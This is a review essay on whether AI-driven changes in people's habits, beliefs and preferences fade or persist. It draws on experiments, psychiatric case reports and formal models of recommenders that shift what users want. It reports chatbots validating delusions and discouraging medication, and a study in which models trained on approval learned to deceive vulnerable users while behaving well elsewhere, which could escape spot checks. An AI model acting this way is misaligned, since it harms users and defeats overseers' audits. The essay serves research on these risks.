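The published values, calculated from unrounded data, are ρ = 0.299 and λ = 1.15. After the payments stop, the gap in the stock shrinks each period to ρ × (1 + λ), or 64%, of its previous size, so the effect has a half-life of just under five weeks. After another six months, the difference in app use between people who had taken the money and everyone else would be less than a minute a day, with those who had taken it still using the apps less.

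That forecast depends heavily on the model. The model's two unknown numbers can be chosen to match the two ratios exactly even if the model is wrong, so the experiment can't show that use keeps climbing back at the same rate. The equations also rule out permanent effects from the start, because any temporary change in use must eventually disappear as long as ρ × (1 + λ) is below 1.

Another result fits the model less well. The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits, which reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Under the model, the reduction should have grown as the habit stock ran down, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to keep to their limits may have faded faster than their habit did. They also note that the lasting effect of the payments might not come from habit in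 the everyday sense. Someone who neglects online friends for three weeks may return to fewer messages, and so have less reason to open the app.

Participants understood that use is habit-forming but hardly acted on that knowledge. They correctly predicted that cutting down would have lasting effects. They knew three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, and could have made cutting down easier by starting early. Yet their early reduction was only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully take their future habits into account. If people treat chatbots the same way, telling them that a habit is forming may do little to stop it.

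People vary widely around these averages. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. A three-week break may therefore have had a lasting effect on only some participants.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the feed algorithms, because people cut down on whole apps, including web browsers, which don't choose content for them. It shows how a break affects the habit of using these apps, and much of that habit might exist without any AI.

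### Copying an AI's mistakes after it has gone

After an AI stops giving advice, people may keep its way of judging as well as the habit of asking for advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with a made-up medical task. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether the patient had a fictional disease. Some saw a recommendation from a supposed AI above each image. The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. These ten were a little harder than the rest, but people working without the AI rarely got them wrong.

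The second of three experiments had 199 participants. Those with the AI got 35% of the difficult images wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. The researchers then removed the AI and showed both groups more images. The error rate fell to 18% among the people who had lost the AI and was 5% among the others. The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 29 percentage points to 13, which means 45% of it remained.

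The third experiment found much less recovery. The error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after its removal, compared with 7% among people who hadn't yet used it, so about 87% of the effect remained. It isn't clear why the two experiments differ so much, since people in the third had seen fewer of the AI's recommendations.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who relied on the AI may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a wrong rule from it. Under the first explanation, errors should fall as people get back into the task, but in the third experiment they didn't fall significantly over 40 images without the AI. The second also fits how people classified new images in which dark and light cells were equally common. The AI had never commented on these images, yet people who had worked with it were more likely to classify them in the direction of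 its mistakes.

The paper describes this influence as long-term, but the researchers removed the AI and tested people in the same session. The bias lasted for minutes after the advice stopped, and nobody knows whether it would have lasted until the next day. People also seem to have received no feedback after the practice round. A doctor who keeps misdiagnosing a particular kind of patient will usually learn of some of her mistakes, which might correct the bias fairly quickly, but she may also have followed the AI's advice for years.

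Vicente and Matute cite similar findings from a 2024 work by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot as evidence that people can learn from machines without being fully aware of it. They also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions. The clinicians seem to have worked out intuitively what the AI based its predictions on.

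The same researchers found the effect again in newer experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In one, students who had no information about the AI's accuracy got 29% of the difficult images wrong with its help and 19% wrong after losing it. Students who had read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong got 13% and 7% wrong. The difference between the groups after the AI's removal wasn't statistically significant, but a more general warning did reduce the inherited bias in the next experiment. In a final experiment, people who had never had the AI's help made fewer errors than even those who had read a warning.

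Warnings did not reduce the influence of biased autocomplete on people who wrote essays with it. They may work better here because a suspicious participant can check the AI's answer by looking at the cells, while people have no comparable way to check an opinion about the death penalty.

### Four weeks of help with fake news

Researchers can also take an AI away to test whether people learned anything from it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people who discuss news with a chatbot get better at spotting fake news on their own. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether four news items were real, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged some new items alone.

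The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the news items they discussed with it by an average of 21 percentage points. But they didn't become better at judging news without it. At the start of the last session, before they had talked to the chatbot that day, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first. The 95% range runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so there may have been no change, but a substantial gain is unlikely.

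When people judged new items immediately after talking to the chatbot, their accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Rani and colleagues suggest that AI help may "degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities". Their data make a lasting loss doubtful, because people did better at the start of a session than their results at the end of the previous one would imply, and they report some recovery between sessions. Tiredness after a long chat, or a short-lived tendency to wait for the AI's answer, would produce the same result.

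Every participant used the chatbot, so there is no control group to show how three sessions of judging news would have affected people without it. People may have become bored, and 28 of the original 105 dropped out. This problem also affects the finding of no lasting skill, because boredom could have lowered everyone's accuracy by the last session and hidden something the chatbot had taught them.

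When people's first judgement of a story was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. Those corrected beliefs about individual stories might have lasted even though the skill never developed. The researchers could have tested this, because the later sessions repeated two items from the previous session, but they left them out of their analysis of accuracy.

How a chatbot responds may affect how much people learn from it. In an exploratory analysis, people were better at spotting fakes at the start of sessions in which the chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46), and worse at the start of those in which it gave the answer immediately (−0.31). But people made these judgements before that day's chat, so the chatbot may have responded differently to people who were already right. To find out whether questions teach more than answers, researchers would have to randomly assign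 people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions or one that gives answers, and test them weeks after taking it away.

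## What everyday use and case reports show

Companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot for all its users at once, including people who have grown attached to it. These events have no randomly assigned comparison group, but they can disrupt much stronger attachments than researchers could create in a three-week experiment.

### When a company changes a companion

In 2023 the company behind the AI companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay from it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a comparison of Reddit posts about this change with posts about OpenAI's later switch to GPT-5. Users of both products complained, but Replika users expressed more sadness and poorer mental health, and more often wrote that their companion's whole personality had gone. For both products, users who described the chatbot as a partner they were attached to were more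 likely to long for the old version.

The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, a beloved pet, or a favourite app, car or game character. Users expected to mourn the companion more than any of the others except the pet, though they didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed. These predictions don't show how long the mourning would last.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after they protested, and announced in early 2026 that outside software would lose access to GPT-4o that February. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes a user who wrote that their companion, Rui, was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried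 all morning and asked for GPT-4o back. Other users complained only that the new model reasoned badly or performed unevenly.

Letting people undo an update to their AI companion seems to help only partly. In an experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), users of AI companions mourned less over an update that made a companion colder if they could go back to the original. Even with that option, their mourning averaged 39 on the study's scale, compared with 16 when the app didn't change.

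It is unclear how long the grief over Replika and GPT-4o lasted, because most of the evidence comes from posts, not from following the people who wrote them over time. Someone who stops posting about GPT-4o may have recovered, found another companion or given up on changing OpenAI's mind.

Some people stop using AI companions altogether. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year, then grieved and stopped using it after an update made it more distant. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that deleting the app worked for some people who chose to quit and failed for others. Some switched to writing stories, drawing or gaming, while others attributed their success to making time for real relationships. These accounts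 may make quitting look easier than it is, since people who go back to a chatbot have less reason to write about how they gave it up.

### Trials of chatbot use and dependence

Trials can follow the same people over time, but they have rarely continued after access to the chatbot ended. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI also studied emotional dependence in the 28-day trial of 981 people in which personal conversations shifted preferences towards AI. The trial compared voice chatbots with text ones, and personal conversations with impersonal ones. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes its aims, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes its measures, which included a dependence scale from 1 to 5. The trial's research questions didn't cover what happens to dependence after people stop using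 the chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group were still using Replika, and 62% of the other group were still playing the games.

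Three weeks of daily chats formed a weaker habit than Wordle did. But researchers paid these participants to chat, and most may never have wanted a companion. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who chose one for themselves, as Rui's user did.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the study period, when people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

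These figures don't show that the benefit grew, because their 95% ranges overlap widely. The published test results imply ranges of about 0.01 to 0.19 during the break and 0.03 to 0.30 afterwards. By the follow-up, 24% of the long-break group and 34% of the one-day group had dropped out, which may also have distorted the comparison.

People on the long break seem to have replaced some of their AI use with human company. They met more people in person, and some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI. If they kept up some of those contacts, the benefit could easily outlast the break. They may also have used AI less after the break than before it, as the habit-stock model predicts. They reported using it less, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use didn't differ significantly.

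The benefit of two weeks without ChatGPT was larger for people with older accounts. One would expect a smaller benefit for them if years of use made the effect on loneliness harder to undo, but they may also have had more to recover from. The trial had no group that had never used AI, so it can't show how much of ChatGPT's original effect on loneliness remained after the two weeks.

Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness and problematic use, and Guingrich and Graziano measured whether people kept chatting, but neither trial tested whether emotional dependence fades once someone stops. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) came close to a natural test of this. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 had stopped using chatbots. The main analyses counted those 108 as having zero use and combined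 them with everyone else, so they don't show how the people who quit were doing. It would be useful to compare them with similar people who carried on, although people who were already feeling better may have been more likely to quit.

### Delusions that grew in conversation

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite evidence against it. Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases of delusions that developed or grew during long conversations with a chatbot.

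*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis. She was short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant when she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot said that it could never replace him, but also told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. Her doctors paused the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs, and the delusions went away completely.

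Three months later she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. Several things could have contributed to the relapse. She had gone back to using ChatGPT heavily, her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept little while travelling. Pierre and colleagues note that ChatGPT did little to encourage the second set of delusions. She recovered after another three days in hospital and planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

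Some doctors have made limiting chatbot use part of the treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. ChatGPT told him that he was having a spiritual awakening and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. His hospital care plan ruled out using ChatGPT. His grandiose ideas weakened over two weeks, and he recovered during a later six-week stay, by the end of which he was taking no medication. He came to see that the chatbot had amplified his ideas, though Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause of his illness.

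*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who named his chatbot Noah and called it the only one who understood him. Noah encouraged him to skip his medication. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections and avoided arguing about whether Noah was right. They explained that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and worked out a plan with him to delete the chat history, limit his use and rely more on a support group. Over about three months, his delusions weakened somewhat, and he began to complain that Noah had misled him.

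His doctors changed his medication, his chatbot use and his social life at around the same time, without rebutting his delusion point by point the way the AI rebutted conspiracy theories in the experiments. The case can't show which of these changes helped. A trial could test the effect of limiting chatbot use by giving every patient the usual treatment and a random half of them a plan for limiting it as well.

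The illness can continue after the delusions end. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her mania cleared up within three weeks of treatment, but she had an episode of depression about two months after she first came to hospital, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

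In all four patients the delusions weakened or disappeared with treatment, so these beliefs were at least partly reversible. These cases don't establish how often people recover, because doctors choose which cases to write up. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that affected people, relatives and friends had sent to a support group, and judged that 102 described delusions. Only 8 reports mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms. Most mentioned neither, so this collection doesn't establish how often people recover either.

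The 4% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many people recovered, because most reports gave no clear information either way and the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about it. The clinicians who coded the reports often disagreed about whether a report mentioned recovery. People who recover fully may be less likely to contact a support group, or may write during the crisis and never send an update.

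Such reports can't show how common these delusions are, because nobody knows how many chatbot users had none or had them and didn't report them. Hospital records do give a total number of patients. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis seemed to have got worse through chatbot use. The chatbot appeared to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and to have triggered new symptoms in only 3 who were previously healthy.

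The true number could be higher, since the search found only patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes. The figure is also a share of psychiatric patients, so it doesn't measure the risk to ordinary users.

Cause is even harder to establish than frequency. Someone who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case heavy use is an early symptom. The content of delusions has also long reflected the technology of the time, so some patients might have had similar delusions about television a generation ago. Pierre and colleagues think the chatbot contributed to their patient's first episode, because the chat logs show it encouraging her belief as the belief formed. But the logs can't show what she would have believed after the same sleepless nights without the chatbot. Better evidence would come from recording chatbot use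 in a large group of people before any fell ill, then comparing how many heavy and light users developed delusions.

### Regret in ordinary conversations

Most people whose minds change in harmful ways never end up in hospital. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. They searched for what the researchers call disempowerment, where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs about reality, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values.

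About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a user's suspicion that the government was following them. Signs of actual distortion were rarer. The models labeled 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) as ones where the user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% (about 270) as ones where the user had acted against their own values.

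Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later said they regretted it. They felt that the messages didn't sound like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. They had apparently returned to their own view, but they couldn't unsend the messages. Other users adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated.

Regret is a poor way to detect lasting changes in belief. A man who still thinks his colleagues are spying on him has no reason to regret believing it, and may be grateful to the chatbot that agreed with him. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment.

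Changes in values may be even harder to detect. The models found no conversation in which a user had clearly ended up with value judgements that weren't her own. Perhaps this never happened that week, but a person whose values have shifted will usually judge the shift by her new values and approve of it.

Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since many people who come to regret following a chatbot's advice never tell it. They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't check whether a user who believed a conspiracy theory during one conversation still believed it a week later. Researchers could learn more by asking a sample of consenting users about the same beliefs a few months after the conversation.

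### Letting an AI form one's beliefs

People can also adopt a chatbot's view without crisis or regret. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as relying on an AI to form, keep or revise a belief. For example, a woman who supports a new tax mainly because a chatbot endorsed it has offloaded that belief. If she had asked the chatbot for the arguments and then made up her own mind, she would have delegated only the research.

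Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions. The person must hold the belief at least partly because of what the AI said, reason or act on it, and continue to be guided by it later and in other situations. In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot for help raising a problem with a partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner has been inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument, and bases other decisions about the relationship on that belief.

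Nobody has yet measured belief offloading as a whole. The paper is conceptual and leaves the size and direction of the effects to future research. Researchers would first need to tighten its definition. The third condition requires the belief to last, but Guingrich and colleagues also say that the first two may be enough. If only lasting beliefs count, a study can't measure what share of offloaded beliefs last, because the answer would be 100% by definition.

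The idea suggests why some beliefs might be easier to undo than others. If someone holds a belief only because a chatbot keeps affirming it, the belief may fade when they stop asking, or change when the company updates the model. But by then they may have built other beliefs on it. Suppose the user in the example learns that the partner was ill, not inconsiderate. They may drop the original belief but still distrust the friends who took the partner's side. A study of offloading would therefore also need to measure related beliefs, which the conspiracy experiments didn't do after their correction.

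### Words that spread through a whole population

Some changes spread beyond the people who use chatbots. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) draws on more than a million hours of recorded speech and finds that, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, speakers began to make more use of words typical of ChatGPT, even when talking spontaneously. The researchers conclude that people absorb vocabulary from language models and use it in their own speech.

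Adopting words that ChatGPT uses often is a mostly harmless change of habit, but it is hard to study. People who have never used ChatGPT can pick up these words from colleagues, podcasts and the news, so hardly anyone who speaks the language and follows the news is still completely unexposed. Comparing users with non-users would therefore underestimate the effect, because the non-users' speech has changed too.

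Researchers have to compare current speech with speech from before ChatGPT's release. They can estimate how often people would use a word today if earlier trends had continued, or track similar words that ChatGPT doesn't favour. Both methods work best soon after the release. Ten years later, so many other things will have changed the language that nobody could say with much confidence how people would have talked without chatbots.

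Taking ChatGPT away wouldn't necessarily reverse the change either, since people would keep learning the words from one another. A belief could spread the same way. If a woman who doesn't use chatbots picks up a false claim from her brother, who got it from one, neither taking the chatbot away nor sending its users a correction would directly affect her. The words or the claim might still go out of fashion, as many do, but without an unexposed group for comparison, it would be hard to tell whether people then spoke and thought as they would have without AI.

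## Formal models of systems that change what people want

Unlike the real world, a mathematical model always has an unexposed comparison group, because the modeller can run the same population again without the AI. A model can also run for a thousand steps, whereas most experiments last weeks. But the modeller must assume how people change, and that assumption often determines whether a change can be undone in the model.

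### Why changing a preference can pay

A recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding posts its users like, or by changing its users so that they are easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. More content may exist for those preferences, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. An algorithm trained to raise long-term engagement will tend to find whatever raises it, including a shift in what users want, even if nobody intends that shift.

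Chatbots can learn something similar. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, the equivalent of a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else, so a developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond.

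### When the reward function can move

Engineers often describe a system like this as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest total score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scoring change too. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

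M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of states the person's mind can be in, and each state θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The important change is in T, the transition rule:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition function gives the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person is in state θ, leads to world state s′ and person state θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and how the person judges it. θ includes anything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and moods, so the formalism doesn't distinguish correcting a false belief from changing a taste.

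On this account, a policy influences someone if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Experimenters make the same comparison when they use a never-exposed group.

In the paper's main example, an AI can at each step either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes such content, so he scores each step with it at −100 and each step without it at +10. Seeing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores steps with it at +100 and steps without it at −100. If the AI then does nothing for one step, his original preferences return. The table compares three steps of showing conspiracy content with three steps of doing nothing.

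| Whose preferences do the scoring | Conspiracy content | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | +30 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | +30 |

Leaving Bob alone is the better choice only in the first row. Existing systems mostly resemble the other two rows. Recommenders trained on clicks score each item by what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on human ratings are closer to the last row, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

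Scoring by the starting preferences also has problems. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI would keep him one, and if he stopped believing the theories, it would try to change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Scoring this way can change people too. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he no longer wants it.

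The system's behavior also depends on how far ahead it plans. When outcomes are scored moment by moment, showing Bob conspiracy content does not raise the total score over two steps but does over three, so a system with the shorter horizon would not show it to him. But a system with a short horizon may show clickbait, which raises engagement now and reduces the user's trust later. Avoiding this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

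Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences who can't return to the first. If the changed person yields a higher average score per step than the unchanged one ever could, by any fixed margin, then a system that plans far enough ahead will change her. Any loss from making the change happens once, while the gain recurs at every later step. Permanence simplifies the proof, but the incentive doesn't depend on it. Bob returns to normal as soon as the showings stop, but changing him still raises the system's score because it can continue the showings.

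### Why unanimous approval favours doing nothing

A natural safeguard is to let the AI act only if every version of the person would approve. Carroll and colleagues propose such a rule, called ParetoUD. A policy passes if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as high as doing nothing. The system then picks a passing policy that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

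Only inaction passes the rule in Bob's case. His original self loses 110 points each time the AI shows a conspiracy video instead of doing nothing, so that self vetoes even one showing, however much his other self would enjoy it. Inaction can never fail, because the rule compares every option with inaction. Each additional way an AI could change someone can add a possible self with a veto but never remove one, so the rule becomes stricter as systems become more influential.

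Under ParetoUD, the AI does nothing in four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through. In the fifth, a man drinks less water than he wants to, and the AI makes him anxious enough about dehydration to drink more. All his possible selves accept this, but Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether those selves should.

The mathematics can't settle such cases, because which preferences should count is an ethical question. In another example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman off the couch, and once she is energised she is glad of it. Many people would want the AI to act in her case and not in Bob's, but any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two alike.

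### A two-state example

How quickly people change and change back can matter as much as whose preferences are used to score the outcome. For example, a hypothetical recommender can show users either a varied feed or one narrow kind of content. Each time an unchanged user sees the narrow content, there is a 10% chance that she will come to want only that. No changed user returns to her old tastes while the recommender keeps showing the narrow content, but once it stops, each has a 2% chance per step of returning.

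share changed after n showings = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

share still changed m steps after they stop = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) × 0.98ᵐ

After ten showings, 65% of users have changed. Half of any unchanged group changes within 7 steps, but it takes about 34 steps for half of a changed group to change back.

| Steps since the showings stopped | Changed, with a 2% return chance | Changed, with no return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% |
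| 10 | 53% | 65% |
| 34 | 33% | 65% |
| 100 | 9% | 65% |

A study that stopped after ten steps with the content and ten without it would find that 82% of the change remained. This is slow fading, not hysteresis, because everyone's preferences eventually return to where they started without any intervention.

Setting the return chance to zero makes the changed state absorbing: people can enter it but never leave. The 65% then stay changed permanently, and if the showings continue, 99.5% of people will have changed after 50. But the state is absorbing only given what the model includes. If someone invented a remedy that worked on 5% of changed users per step, half of them would return within 14 steps.

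Researchers would find it very hard to tell a zero chance of return from a small one. If they watched 100 changed users for 50 steps and saw none return, the true chance could still be as high as 0.06% per step, at 95% confidence. At that rate, half of the users would return within about 1,150 steps, or just over three years if each step is a day.

Adding a reward for clicks to the model shows when the system gains from changing users. Suppose an unchanged user clicks once per step on a varied feed and never on the narrow content, while a changed user clicks twice per step on the narrow content. Over 16 steps, the varied feed earns more clicks. Over 17 or more, showing everyone the narrow content earns more. The return chance doesn't affect this result because the system never stops showing the narrow content. A company could therefore profit from an entirely reversible change without its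 users ever finding out that the change was reversible.

### Putting a price on the shift

Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such preference shifts before a company releases a recommender, and to train the recommender to avoid them. They trained a neural network on records of what users had been shown and what they had chosen, and it learned to infer each user's current preferences and predict how they would change. The researchers could then test a new recommender on users simulated by the network and see how their preferences changed.

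They also needed a standard for acceptable shifts, and they chose two reference points they considered fairly safe rather than defining which shifts were good. One was the user's initial preferences, and the other was how her preferences would have developed if she had seen randomly selected content, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised recommender was rewarded for choices that scored well by her current preferences and by both reference points.

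| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, by steering users' preferences towards a point where their behaviour was more predictable. By users' original standards, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The penalty cut engagement by 30% and kept users much closer to both references. The penalised recommender's higher total is expected, since it was trained to maximise that total. The lost engagement is more informative, because it is what a company would have to give up.

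These figures come from a test in which the recommenders had access to the simulated users themselves. A real company would have only its predictive network. A penalised recommender trained entirely on the network still achieved a true total of 15.52, so using the network lost little. But the network overestimated the dangerous system's score, giving a total of 7.17 for an unpenalised recommender whose true total was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is enough for choosing between them, but a regulator that relied on its estimates and set a minimum score of 5 would have passed the unpenalised recommender when it should have failed.

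All the users were simulated, and the rules for how they changed their minds came from an economic theory. The researchers also deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation. Real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world and on many other things that click records don't show.

### Influence budgets

Kanwal and Tran would set a hard limit instead of a price. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

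Δ(t) = distance between E[θₜ under π] and E[θₜ under π₀]

A policy is allowed only if it meets two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

B is the influence budget for the whole period. The baseline might be minimal intervention. For a teaching system, it might instead be a human tutor, so that changes any good teaching would cause don't count against the budget.

The budget adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting shift keeps using it after the AI has stopped. In the two-state example, let Δ be the probability that a user has changed, with a baseline of no showings. Ten showings use 4.1 points while they are happening and another 31.9 while users slowly return, so 89% of the total comes afterwards. If nobody ever returns, the same ten showings add 0.65 points at every later step, reaching 36 after 49 steps and growing without limit. Over a long enough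 period, no finite budget allows a permanent change of any size, so the budget penalises irreversibility without having to define it.

The second condition is supposed to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits distance from the baseline. A cap of 0.3 would allow three showings in the example (27% changed) and forbid a fourth (34%), whether they took place over an hour or a year. Limiting speed would require comparing each step with the one before. Averaging before measuring the distance also lets opposite shifts cancel out, so a feed equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right could have a measured distance of zero.

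Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, including that the person should endorse the whole course of events in retrospect. Used alone, this constraint would have the same weakness as scoring by final preferences, since Bob the conspiracy theorist is delighted with how things turned out. A budget measured against a baseline doesn't depend on his approval. But Kanwal and Tran don't specify the values of B and δ_max, which baseline to use, or how to measure distance.

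### Can the person still get back?

Research on robots and other agents that might damage their surroundings offers a more direct way to penalise irreversibility. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable state y is from state x as:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much delay matters. The simplest penalty is 1 − R, with R measured from the present state to a baseline.

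In the two-state example, the penalty for a changed user depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, delay does not affect the penalty, so it is 0 when the user has a 2% chance of returning and 1, the maximum, when the user cannot return. In the 2% case, the penalty rises to 0.34 when γ is 0.99 and to 0.85 when γ is 0.9. Choosing γ therefore means deciding how long a return can take before the change is penalized almost as heavily as a permanent one.

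R also assumes the best available policy, which here means stopping the showings. A company that could let its users recover, but never does, would get the same low penalty as one that stops tomorrow. For changes in people, it would make more sense to measure how likely users are to return to their earlier state under the policy the company will actually follow.

The simple penalty also reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a second vase adds no penalty once the first is broken. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer relative reachability, which penalizes the average reduction in how reachable all states are, compared with the baseline. Applied to tastes, this measure would penalize a system more for closing off ten possible interests than for closing off one. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a related method in which an agent learns from experience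 which transitions are hard to reverse, using a quantity that rises with each of them, so nobody has to list them in advance.

The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gains by preventing changes it would not have caused. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. An AI companion with the same penalty would have a reason to stop a teenager from losing interest in it as they grow up.

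If an agent's penalty is measured against a world in which it never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it. An app that had helped someone stop smoking would likewise reduce its penalty by bringing back the craving. Kanwal and Tran's budget could create the same incentive if the baseline is no intervention, because welcome and unwelcome changes both use it up.

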